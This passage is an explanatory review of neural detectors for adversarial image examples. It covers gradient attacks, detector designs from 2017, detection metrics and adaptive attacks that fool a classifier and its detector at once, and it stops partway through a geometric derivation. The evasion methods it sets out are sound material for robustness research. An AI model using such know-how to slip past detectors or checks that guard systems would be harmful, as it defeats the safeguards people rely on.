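# Why neural detectors of adversarial examples can be fooled like the classifiers they guard

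## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and neural detectors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. In the best-known case, the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after Goodfellow and two colleagues added a faint pattern of noise. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the picture and reviews 29 ways of making such inputs.

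The obvious remedy is a classifier that labels adversarial examples correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that no defence had yet managed this, and that the difficulty had turned researchers towards detection. A detector either accepts each input as clean or rejects it as adversarial. Rejecting an input is less useful than labelling it correctly, but it is still worth doing. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) give the example of a face-recognition system, which could pass a rejected picture to a human.

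Three groups published neural detectors in 2017. A neural detector is itself a classifier, with the labels "clean" and "adversarial" in place of "panda" and "gibbon", so an attacker may be able to fool it by the same means. Researchers have reached different conclusions about this, partly because they built different detectors and partly because they tested them against attackers who knew different amounts. Nearly all the evidence concerns images.

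### Decision boundaries and distance

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score as the label. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The classifier therefore divides the space into regions, each with one label. The decision boundary between two labels is the set of points where their scores tie and no other score is higher.

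An adversarial example is then a point just across a boundary from a clean input. Wiyatno and colleagues write the usual definition as two conditions on the changed input x′, given the clean input x:

d(x′, x) < ε and ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x)

Here ŷ is the classifier's label, d is a distance, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The definition uses a small ε in place of a human judgement that the picture still shows a panda. If ε were large enough, an attacker could paste in a picture of a gibbon.

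The two main distances are L2 and L-infinity. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest change to any single number. Suppose a picture of four grey pixels goes from (100, 100, 50, 50) to (103, 100, 46, 50). The changes are 3, 0, −4 and 0, so the L2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the L-infinity distance is 4.

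L-infinity and L2 distances can differ widely on a full-size image. Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 1, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, gives an L-infinity distance of only 1 but an L2 distance of √3072, or about 55. Raising a single value by 55 gives about the same L2 distance, but an L-infinity distance of 55. An L-infinity limit therefore allows a faint change everywhere, whereas an L2 limit lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. Distances also depend on the pixel scale, which runs from 0 to 255 in some papers and from 0 to 1 in others, so one step of brightness counts as 1 in the former and about 0.004 in the latter.

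Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that a decision boundary can lie close to an ordinary photograph because many small changes to the input add up. For example, a neuron might multiply each of 3,072 input numbers by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. Changing one input number by 1 moves the sum by 0.01, while changing every input number by 1, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the sum by about 31. The L-infinity distance is 1 in both cases. As Metzen and colleagues recount, Tanay and Griffin objected that the neuron's ordinary activation also grows with the number of dimensions, so the shift need not be large by comparison. Tanay and Griffin proposed that a learned boundary often lies close to the region the data occupy and at a slight tilt to it, so that a short step off that region crosses the boundary. Wiyatno and colleagues still considered the cause an open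 question in 2019. The arguments about detectors mostly require only that adversarial examples exist and that attackers can find them.

### How attackers find them

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases.

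The fast gradient sign method computes this gradient once and moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The basic iterative method, a close relative of projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the move in small steps and pulls the picture back inside the budget after each one. DeepFool treats the boundaries around the current point as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradient descent to search for the smallest L2 change that gives the picture a label of the attacker's choice. Some of the detector papers also use a fifth method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels chosen for their effect on the label.

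The Carlini-Wagner attack deserves a closer look, because so much of the later evidence rests on it. For a target label t it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(highest rival score − score of t, −κ)

If the best rival has a score of 5 and the target a score of 2, ℓ is 3. On the boundary ℓ is 0. With κ set to 0, the search gains nothing by lowering ℓ further, so it produces an example that the classifier only just assigns to the target class. A larger κ pushes the example deeper into the target's region, until the target's score leads by κ. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to keeping the distance short. If c is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the picture ends up far from the original, so the attack finds c by binary search.

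The fast and iterative methods work within a fixed limit ε on the size of the change, so papers that use them report how many pictures changed label at that ε. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for a small change that alters the label, so their results are naturally measured by the average distance they needed. A defence can increase that distance even if the attack still succeeds every time. The attacks also differ considerably in strength. Carlini and Wagner point out that the fast method was meant to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, not to be a strong attack.

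### Three neural detectors of 2017

The simplest design is a separate network that takes the picture itself as input. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) started with an ordinary classifier trained on clean data. They attacked it to make an adversarial version of every training picture, then trained a second network to distinguish the adversarial pictures (labeled 1) from the clean originals (labeled 0). The classifier stays unchanged, and the detector filters its inputs. Gong and colleagues saw the main advantage as being able to add the filter to a working system without modifying the system or making assumptions about the classifier.

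Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, did without a second network and gave the classifier an extra label. A network for the ten handwritten digits thus has eleven outputs, and the eleventh means "adversarial". Its input is whatever the classifier reads, and the authors tried it on Android malware and medical measurements as well as digits. The training goes in two rounds. They train a first model on clean data and compute adversarial examples against it. Then they train a new model on both sets, with every adversarial example assigned to the extra class, in batches of two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial inputs. All the weights of the new model take part, so the same weights serve for classification and for detection, and the defence can cost some accuracy on clean data. (The same paper also contains a statistical test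 that compares whole batches of inputs with the training data. It cannot say which input in a batch is adversarial, and it is not a neural detector.)

Metzen and colleagues' detector is a small subnetwork that branches off the classifier at some layer. It takes that layer's activations as input, which are the intermediate numbers the classifier computes on its way to a label. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the picture is adversarial. They first train the classifier as usual and generate one adversarial example for each training picture, which gives a balanced set twice the size of the original. Then they freeze the classifier's weights and train only the subnetwork on this set.

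Their CIFAR-10 experiments used 45,000 pictures, an adversarial counterpart of each, and a 32-layer classifier. They found by trial where to attach the subnetwork. For most attacks, it worked best at a middle layer, where the classifier has already extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the picture's full resolution. For DeepFool, a later layer worked better.

An attacker who can only change the picture can still attack a subnetwork that takes activations, not the picture, as input. The activations are a function of the picture, and the detector's output is a function of the activations. The output is therefore a function of the picture, with values between 0 and 1, and an attacker can compute its gradient by the same method as the classifier's. For a given threshold, say 0.5, the points at which the output equals the threshold form a decision boundary in the space of pictures.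 The separate network of Gong and colleagues also has such a boundary, and in the design of Grosse and colleagues it is the border of the eleventh region.

### What the attacker knows

In all three recipes, the adversarial training examples come from attacks on a classifier alone. An attack that ignores the detector is called a static attack. An adaptive attack targets both the classifier and the detector, so the altered image must get the wrong label and also pass as clean. This is the most important distinction in this literature, but papers use different terms for it.

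Metzen and colleagues speak of a static adversary, who has access only to the classifier, and a dynamic adversary, who also has the detector and its gradient. Their dynamic adversary replaces the classifier's loss with a weighted sum,

(1 − σ) · (classifier's loss) + σ · (detector's loss)

and raises both at once, with σ between 0 and 1 setting the balance. In practice it takes small steps in which each loss votes on every pixel. With σ = 0.3 and a step size of 0.25, the value they used, a pixel moves by 0.25 when the two votes agree. When they disagree it moves by 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1, in the classifier's favour. At σ = 0 the attack is static again. At σ = 1 only the detector counts, and the attacker can satisfy it trivially by leaving the clean picture as it is. For that reason the authors left out of their count any changed picture that the classifier still labelled correctly.

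Carlini and Wagner classify attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists, and so makes static attacks. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector in full, including its weights, and makes adaptive attacks. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and its training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute detector on other data and attacks it, hoping that the resulting adversarial examples will also fool the real detector. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, a property known as transferability. The attack is still adaptive in the sense used here, since it takes the detector into account.

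Gong and colleagues describe a "second-round" attack that fits neither term neatly. They took pictures that were already adversarial for the classifier and changed them again to fool the detector. The attacker knows about the detector but targets the two networks one after the other, and nothing in the second step ensures that the pictures still fool the classifier.

Grosse and colleagues use "adaptive" for an attacker who switches to a method the detector did not meet in training, and also for one who works through a substitute model. An attack that changes only its method is still static. Their design builds the detector into the classifier as an extra "adversarial" class, so anyone who attacks the finished model attacks both together, and whether the attack is adaptive depends on its goal. The fast gradient sign method only pushes a picture away from its true label, and if the picture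 lands in the "adversarial" class, the attack has been detected. With JSMA, they steered each picture towards the likeliest wrong class other than "adversarial", which is an adaptive goal, though JSMA is a fairly weak method.

### Detections, false alarms and robust accuracy

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Neither means much without the other, since a detector that rejects every input has a detection rate of 100%.

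Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues and tested it on their own attack, with a zero-knowledge attacker. The best version they could train had a detection rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%. If a system with this detector receives 1,000 clean pictures and 10 adversarial ones, it rejects about 8 of the adversarial pictures and 280 of the clean ones. Only about one alarm in 36 is genuine, and a person who has to check them all will soon stop looking. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, the same detector would raise 81 genuine alarms for every 28 false ones, but attacks are probably rare in most uses.

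A single accuracy figure doesn't show this. Metzen and colleagues report "detectability", the detector's accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, where guessing gives 0.5. The detector in the example would score (0.81 + 0.72) / 2, or about 0.77. A score of 0.6 could come from a detector that rejects a fifth of all attacks and no clean pictures, or from one that rejects every attack and four-fifths of the clean pictures. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask authors to report both rates, and at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Authors can usually reach 1% by adjusting the detector's threshold, which raises or lowers both rates together. At that rate, the 1,000 clean pictures would produce 10 false alarms.

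The false positive rate also depends on which clean inputs one tests. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a non-image example, a detector network trained only on simulated events. At strict thresholds it accepted around 80% of clean events, and it flagged some real, unaltered events as adversarial. The paper concludes that one cannot assume real clean data behave like simulated clean data.

Even together, the two rates don't measure what happens to the attacks that get through. An adversarial change that fools one classifier may not fool another, so an input can slip past a detector and still receive the right label. Grosse and colleagues therefore sort attacked inputs into three groups: detected, recovered (accepted and given the original label) and error. In one of their tests, they used faint changes computed on a substitute model without the extra class. The model detected only 56%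 of the inputs but recovered another 43%, and the attacker succeeded with under 2%.

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of inputs that meet two conditions. The system must accept the clean input and label it correctly, and for every possible change within the budget, it must either reject the changed input or label it correctly. Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels 90 out of 100 clean pictures, but for 30 of those 90 an attacker finds a change within the budget that the system accepts and mislabels. Its robust accuracy with detection is then at most 60%. A detector that rejects everything scores zero because it fails on the clean pictures. Rejecting a changed picture counts as a success even if the change was harmless, so the measure somewhat favors detectors that reject too readily.

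The figure is "at most" 60% because the definition covers every change within the budget, and an attack tries only some of them. A better attacker might get a 31st picture past the detector. Testing can therefore lower the estimate but never confirm it. Showing that the true figure is at least some value requires a proof that covers all the changes, and researchers call such a result certified.

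## The case that a network can learn to recognise perturbations

Metzen and colleagues tested whether a detector can learn to recognise adversarial changes, acknowledging that these are often too small for a person to see. Their experiments gave advocates of neural detectors the strongest evidence they had in 2017. Most of the experiments used static attacks, in which the attacker has access to the classifier but not the detector. They considered access to the detector a stronger assumption, because a system often has to show its labels to users but can keep the detector's output hidden.

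### Detection on CIFAR-10

The 32-layer classifier was a residual network, a common design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. It labelled 91.3% of the clean test pictures correctly. Metzen and colleagues tried the detector at five depths: at the input, after the first convolutional layer, and after each of three groups of residual blocks. For most attacks, the best middle layer was the one after the first group of residual blocks.

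They attacked the classifier with the fast method and with L2 and L-infinity versions of the iterative method and DeepFool. They set L-infinity limits of 1 to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale for the fast and iterative methods, and L2 limits of 20 to 80 for the iterative method. An L2 change of 80, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, is about 1.4 steps of brightness per value. They reported that people could not perceive the change at any of these settings.

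Detectability is the detector's accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial. It was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. An attacker who ignored the detector could generally fool the classifier more often by using a larger perturbation budget, but this also made the perturbations easier to detect. At a given level of detectability, DeepFool reduced the classifier's accuracy most, followed by the iterative method and then the fast method. The L2 versions were slightly harder to detect than the L-infinity versions.

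The adversarial half of the test set contains an attacked copy of every test picture, whether or not the attack worked. If the classifier still gets 25% of the attacked pictures right, a quarter of the pictures that the detector is supposed to reject are harmless. The detectability score therefore measures how well the detector recognises an attack's output, which isn't quite the same as how many successful attacks it stops. A detectability of 90% can also mean that the detector rejects one clean picture in ten. Still, the detector did far better than guessing on changes that people can't see.

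### Ten classes of ImageNet

CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so Metzen and colleagues repeated the static experiment on larger photographs and with a different type of classifier. They drew ten classes at random from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Using only ten saved computing time and avoided very similar classes, which would have made the attacker's task too easy. They used 10,000 pictures for training and 500 for testing. The classifier was VGG16, an existing network without residual blocks, and the detector took its input from a late layer.

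Detectability was at least 85% for every attack and budget except the iterative attack with an L2 budget of 400, the smallest of the three L2 budgets. A detector trained on the output of this attack did no better than guessing. At VGG16's usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, an L2 change of 400 changes each colour value by about one step if the attacker spreads it evenly.

Metzen and colleagues also trained a detector on the same attack with a budget of 1,200, and it reached 78% accuracy on the pictures with a budget of 400. A network of this design can therefore separate most of these faintly changed pictures from clean ones, even though training on them did not produce weights that do so. The researchers suspect that the training got stuck in a poor local optimum or on a plateau, where the loss hardly changes whichever way the weights move.

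A plausible explanation is that the larger changes contain the same pattern in a stronger form. A network with random initial weights responds only weakly to a faint pattern, so the gradient provides little training signal. It can learn the strong version more easily, and the features it learns then also respond to the faint one.

This result helps the advocates, because it shows that a failure to train a detector doesn't prove an attack undetectable. It also shows that learning the detector's boundary is harder than it appears from the CIFAR-10 figures, since a defender with the right training data and a suitable network can still end up with a useless detector. Metzen and colleagues had not tuned the attachment point, network structure or training settings for ImageNet, and they thought other choices might have worked better.

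### Why a tiny change might leave a trace

To explain their results, Metzen and colleagues used the boundary-tilting account from Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). Photographs occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible pictures, since a picture with random pixel values almost never shows anything recognisable. The classifier's boundary crosses this region to separate the classes, but no training data constrain it outside the region, so it can lie close to the data and almost parallel to them.

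Tanay and Griffin worked this out for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. In one of their examples, the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. A boundary at right angles to the first direction splits the data in the middle. Tilting the boundary towards the second direction, from 9 degrees away from this position to 81 degrees, changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, so the classifier's accuracy stays almost the same.

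The distance to the boundary does not. It shrinks with the cosine of the angle, so an input that lies 1 unit from the upright boundary lies 0.99 units from it at 9 degrees and only 0.16 units at 81 degrees. (Metzen and colleagues measure the tilt from the data instead, so a boundary at 81 degrees in this example has a slight tilt of 9 degrees in their terms.)

The same example shows how a detector could work. Suppose a clean input lies at (1, 0), where the first coordinate is the direction of high variance. The nearest point on the boundary at 81 degrees is about (0.98, −0.15). An attacker who takes the shortest route there barely changes the first coordinate but changes the second by 0.15, or about 150 standard deviations. A detector that rejects every input whose second coordinate is more than 0.01 from zero would catch this attack and raise practically no false alarms. The low variance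 that allows the boundary to tilt with almost no loss of accuracy also makes the attacker's step easy to detect.

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and images have thousands of directions in which they vary little, so nobody can specify in advance which direction a detector should check. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the detector only has to recognise inputs that have moved off the data towards a nearby class boundary, and that it might learn the relevant directions implicitly from the adversarial training examples.

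Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) provided some independent evidence for this in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They used principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in a data set from most variance to least. They found that adversarial images put abnormal emphasis on the low-ranked components, as one would expect if attacks exploit boundaries that tilt along directions of low variance. They also argued that an attacker must make the image less abnormal to get past their detectors.

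Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples in neural networks, had suggested an explanation less favourable to detection. They speculated that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered densely throughout the space, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A random input would almost never land in a pocket, but every picture would have one nearby. The nearest pocket would not need to lie in any particular direction, so a detector might find no common pattern to learn. Tanay and Griffin objected that the analogy does not explain why a network would create such pockets.

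They also argued against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, that many small changes add up in a high-dimensional space. They constructed two classes of 10,000-pixel pictures. In both classes the left half was random noise, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so its answer could be changed only by visibly shifting the right half from black towards white or the reverse. A linear classifier in a high-dimensional space therefore need not have adversarial examples.

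If a tilted boundary is the cause, straightening it would be a better remedy than adding a detector. Tanay and Griffin straightened the boundary of a linear classifier with stronger regularisation, which makes the boundary simpler but the fit to the training data worse. Metzen and colleagues replied that it was completely unclear how to regularise a neural network to the same effect. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that training a classifier on adversarial examples removes the tilt. If so, attacks on such a classifier stay closer to the data, and a detector that relies on movement away from the data has less evidence to use.

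### The need for regular attacks

To be detectable, adversarial changes must both move pictures off the data and have something in common from one picture to the next, because the detector is a small network that has to work on pictures it did not see in training. Metzen and colleagues discuss evidence for and against such shared structure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found universal perturbations, single patterns of noise that fool a network when added to a large share of ImageNet pictures, which suggests that adversarial changes share some structure. But they also found many universal perturbations that had little in common with one another. An attack that computes a separate change for each picture may therefore have many to choose from, and a detector would struggle if the attack chose among them irregularly.

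Metzen and colleagues take their detection results as a sign that the attacks they tested generate adversarial examples in a regular way. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to adversarial examples in general. The fast method, the iterative method and DeepFool all start at the clean picture and follow the classifier's gradients without any random choices, so it isn't surprising that their outputs resemble each other. The experiments don't rule out other adversarial examples, equally close to the clean picture, that these methods never produce. Metzen and colleagues recognised this and proposed, as future work, attacks that use randomness to make their outputs less regular.

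They had another argument that does not depend on regularity. The inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector are a subset of those that fool the classifier, and the authors expected this subset to be small. Adding a detector can't create new ways of getting a wrong label accepted. But even if such inputs are rare, an attacker who searches for them may find them easily. In the authors' own adaptive test, detectability fell close to chance, which led them to propose a hardened detector.

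### Transfer across budgets and attacks

Metzen and colleagues also checked whether a detector trained on one kind of change recognises others. They first kept the attack the same and varied how large a change it could make. On both data sets, detectors trained on small changes worked reasonably well on larger ones, but detectors trained on large changes generally did worse on smaller ones.

A simple example explains this. Suppose an attack moves every input 1 unit off the data in some direction. A detector that separates these inputs from clean ones must place its boundary less than 1 unit away, so it also catches an attack that moves inputs 3 units in the same direction. A detector trained on the 3-unit attack can place its boundary 2 units away without making any mistakes in training, but it then accepts every input moved by only 1 unit. This suggests training on the smallest changes that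 still fool the classifier, but the failure at an L2 budget of 400 shows that such changes can be too faint to learn from directly.

The next experiments varied the attack. The table gives the results for ten-class ImageNet as percentages, with one row for each detector. The iterative attacks had budgets of 2 in L-infinity distance and 800 in L2 distance.

| Detector trained on | Tested on fast | Tested on iterative, L-infinity | Tested on iterative, L2 | Tested on DeepFool, L2 | Tested on DeepFool, L-infinity |
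|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| Iterative, L2 | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

When a detector is tested on a different attack, its detection rate falls twice as far as its detectability score. Half of each test set consists of adversarial pictures, and the other half is the same clean pictures every time, so the false positive rate stays the same and only the detection rate can change. The detector trained on the fast method scores 89% on its own attack and 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool, so its detection rate falls by about 56 points. To score 89%, it must have detected between 78% and 100% of the fast method's pictures, so it detected between 22% and 44% of DeepFool's.

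The detector trained on the L2 iterative attack has the same problem, scoring 90% on that attack but 61% on the L-infinity version. The detectors trained on DeepFool never fall below 81%, and one of them does slightly better on the L-infinity iterative attack than the detector trained on that attack, though with only 500 test pictures a gap of a point or two means little. Metzen and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. DeepFool looks for a small perturbation that crosses the classifier's decision boundary. If a detector is trained on such perturbations, its own boundary may have to lie close to the clean data, so that cruder attacks fall on the adversarial side.

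The CIFAR-10 results only partly fit this rule. Detectors trained on the iterative method recognised the weaker fast method, but not the reverse. Detectors trained on either the L2 or the L-infinity version of the iterative method also worked well on the other version. But detectors trained on DeepFool, the strongest attack, did poorly on the other attacks, whereas those trained on the iterative method did relatively well on DeepFool. The paper doesn't explain why the two data sets differ. The reason may be that the DeepFool detectors were attached to a later layer than the others on CIFAR-10, while all the detectors on ImageNet were attached to the same layer.

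A second group tested the subnetwork for *SafetyNet* (2017), a paper on a rival detector, and found that it was easily fooled by attacks it had not been trained on. Metzen and colleagues judged the subnetwork less harshly, though their table contains results that would support either conclusion.

This pattern makes sense because the detector is trained only to separate clean pictures from the output of one attack, and it has no examples to fix its boundary in the rest of the space. It catches another attack if that attack moves pictures in a similar direction and at least as far. A good transfer result therefore shows that two attacks overlap, but it is weaker evidence that the detector has learned what adversarial examples have in common. Metzen and colleagues wrote that security applications would need detectors that reliably recognise many kinds of attack at once, and they left training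 such detectors to future work.

Researchers have since tried to train detectors that recognise many attacks without collecting examples of each one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, start with noise from the fast gradient sign method alone. They fit a normal distribution to this noise, shift the distribution at random for each batch of training pictures, and add noise drawn from the shifted distribution to selected parts of half the pictures. The detector learns to tell these pictures from the untouched ones.

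On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they tested the detector on five gradient-based attacks that it had not seen in training, with an attacker who did not know the detector. They report an AUROC of at least 0.98 for each attack. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial picture higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For attacks that use generative models, the reported AUROC ranges from 0.92 to 0.99.

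Wang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that the noise distributions of different attacks are "proximal". They call two distributions proximal if some positive number is larger than the distance between them, which is true of any two distributions a finite distance apart. The theorem therefore adds little, and the support for the regularity argument comes from their experiments.

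## The case that a detector adds one more boundary to cross

The neural detectors of 2017 did well against attacks that ignored them, and critics accept most of those results. They object that an attacker who knows about the detector will choose a different change, one that crosses the classifier's boundary but stays on the accepted side of the detector's. They add that this change usually needs to be only a little larger. Carlini and Wagner supported the objection with attacks on all three designs. They wrote that since adversarial examples can fool one classifier, "it makes sense that adversarial examples can fool a classifier and detector".

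Every rule that accepts some inputs and rejects others has a boundary, so having one can't in itself be the detector's flaw. The critics also need to show that an attacker can get past the detector's boundary with little effort. Some of their reasons for thinking so come from how neural networks respond to small changes in the input, and others from what the detector's training data leave out.

### How small changes add up in a detector

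When an attacker makes a small change δ to a picture, a differentiable score changes by about g · δ, where g is the score's gradient. This product is the change in each pixel value times the score's slope with respect to that value, summed over the picture. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε (an L-infinity limit) can therefore change the score by up to about ε · m · n, where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute slope. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived this formula for linear classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

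The derivation doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it also applies to a detector's score. Suppose a detector gives a CIFAR-10 picture a logit of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability that the picture is adversarial, and the average slope is 0.001 per step of brightness. Changing all 3,072 values by one step each can then lower the logit by about 3.07, to just below zero, so the detector accepts the picture.

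Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a logistic regression, a linear model that, like a detector, uses one score to choose between two labels. It told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

They argued that deep networks have the same weakness because their designers choose components that respond almost linearly to make training easier. The rectified linear unit, for example, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The detector subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues uses these units throughout, so if the argument holds for classifiers, it should also hold for this detector.

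Resistance to random noise is a poor guide to this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on pictures with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. They still mislabelled 86% and 90% of the pictures altered by the fast method, compared with 89% for a classifier trained without noise. Random changes mostly cancel out in the sum, but an attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction.

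Tanay and Griffin disputed that this adding-up causes adversarial examples, but the critics' argument holds as long as the detector's score moves easily, whatever the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves raise a more serious qualification. A large enough network can represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training has no term that favours such a function. The detector acquires the classifier's weakness because it is trained in the same way, and different training might avoid it.

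### What the training attacks leave open

As the transfer results suggested, training doesn't determine a detector's output on pictures unlike the clean ones and the chosen attacks' outputs, so its performance can change abruptly. Gong and colleagues trained their separate detector on CIFAR-10 pictures that the fast method had altered by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejected 99.97% of new pictures altered by 0.03 and all of those altered by 0.1 or 0.3, with a false positive rate of only 0.04%. But it rejected only 0.3% of pictures altered by 0.01, which is about two and a half steps of brightness.

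The figures don't show how many of these more faintly altered pictures fooled the classifier, so they don't measure successful attacks. But an attacker could produce such pictures just by making the changes smaller, without knowing anything about the detector's weights.

Changing the attack method had a similar effect. A detector trained on the fast method was over 99% accurate on that method's pictures but did badly on JSMA's, and the reverse was also true. A detector trained on both methods was over 99% accurate on both. Gong and colleagues remarked that the detector caught either nearly all the adversarial pictures in a set or almost none.

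Grosse and colleagues found that detection transferred from JSMA to the fast method but not the other way. Their digit model with the extra "adversarial" class, when trained on the fast method, detected under 10% of JSMA pictures and gave a wrong digit for the rest. When trained on JSMA, it detected 77% of the fast method's pictures at the smallest size tested and more than 96% at larger sizes. They wrote that training on samples from the whole input space, except where the real classes lie, would in theory avoid any assumption about the attacker but is infeasible in practice.

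However, neural networks often generalise beyond their training data, and detectors can too. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained only on PGD that kept much of its accuracy on four other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner. But these attacks did not target the detector. An attacker who does target it will search for inputs where it fails to generalise, so good average accuracy on other attacks provides little protection.

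Gong and colleagues believed their second-round attack tested this. They applied the fast method to the detector, starting from pictures that already fooled the classifier, and the detector still rejected all of them. They concluded that adversarial pictures are hard to disguise. When they applied the same attack to clean pictures, the detector rejected at least 99% of those as well. A simpler explanation for both results is that the detector had learned to recognise the fast method's noise, and the second round added more of it. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would fare against an attacker who searches for a different kind of change.

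Grosse and colleagues argued more generally that adversarial examples must be detectable, because the classifier would label them correctly if they had the same distribution as its training data. At most, this shows that the two distributions differ, not that a given detector's boundary separates them. An attacker can also choose the adversarial distribution after the defender has fixed that boundary.

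Carlini and Wagner also tried the statistical test that Grosse and colleagues had proposed for whole batches of inputs. It detected no significant difference between clean digits and 100 digits altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack. It also detected none on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 images. The test relies on an approximation, so it may have missed a real difference, but any such difference is evidently hard to find.

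### One classifier with a reject label

An attacker can treat the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with one extra label, "reject". For CIFAR-10, this gives eleven labels. Grosse and colleagues built their model this way from the start. Carlini and Wagner showed how to write a separate detector in the same form. Let Z_i(x) be the classifier's score for class i, and let D(x) be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector considers the input adversarial. The combined classifier G has the scores

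G_i(x) = Z_i(x) for each ordinary class i

G_reject(x) = (D(x) + 1) · (highest Z_i(x))

For example, suppose the classifier's highest score is 6, for "dog". If D is 0.5, the reject score is 1.5 × 6 = 9, which beats 6, and the combined classifier rejects the picture. If D is −0.5, the reject score is 3, and the answer is "dog". At D = 0 the two scores tie, so the detector's boundary has become an ordinary boundary between two labels. (This works as long as the classifier's highest score is positive.)

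The combined classifier, which has "reject" as an extra label, makes the same decisions as the original classifier and detector together. An attack that can make a classifier output a chosen label can therefore make this one output a wrong label other than "reject". If it succeeds, the original classifier mislabels the picture and the detector accepts it, so the attacker doesn't need a separate method for the detector.

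A detector added to a fixed classifier can reject inputs but doesn't change their labels, so the nearest misclassified input that it accepts can't be closer than the nearest misclassified input was before. Grosse and colleagues retrain the whole model, which also moves the boundaries between the ordinary classes. The nearest accepted error could then be closer or farther away, and any gain may come partly from the retraining.

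Treating the classifier and detector as a single classifier shows that the attacker still faces the same kind of problem, but not how hard that problem is. The detector is only as useful as the distance it adds between an input and the nearest error it accepts. In a classifier with eleven labels, that error might be just beyond the original classifier's nearest error, or so far away that anyone would notice the change.

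### An illustration with straight boundaries

The extra distance depends on the angle between the two boundaries. Suppose both are straight, and a clean picture lies 1 unit to the left of the class boundary. The detector only just accepts the picture, and its score rises fastest in a direction 30 degrees away from straight right. If the attacker moves the picture straight right, the score rises and the detector rejects it. The attacker can avoid this by moving at right angles to the direction in which the score rises fastest, at 60 degrees to straight right. Each unit of movement then brings the picture only half a unit closer to the class boundary, so the attacker needs a change of 2 units instead of 1.

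In general, let a be the L2 distance to the class boundary, u the unit vector pointing straight at it, and v the unit vector along which the detector's score rises fastest. Let ρ = u · v, the cosine of the angle between them. A change δ succeeds if it meets two conditions:

u · δ ≥ a, so that the picture crosses the class boundary

v · δ ≤ 0, so that the detector's score does not rise

Without a detector, the shortest change is a · u, which changes the detector's score in proportion to aρ. If ρ is zero or negative, the score doesn't rise, so both conditions hold and the detector doesn't make the required change any longer.

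If ρ is positive but less than 1, one can write u as ρv + √(1−ρ²) w, where w is a unit vector at right angles to v. This gives

u · δ = ρ (v · δ) + √(1−ρ²) (w · δ)

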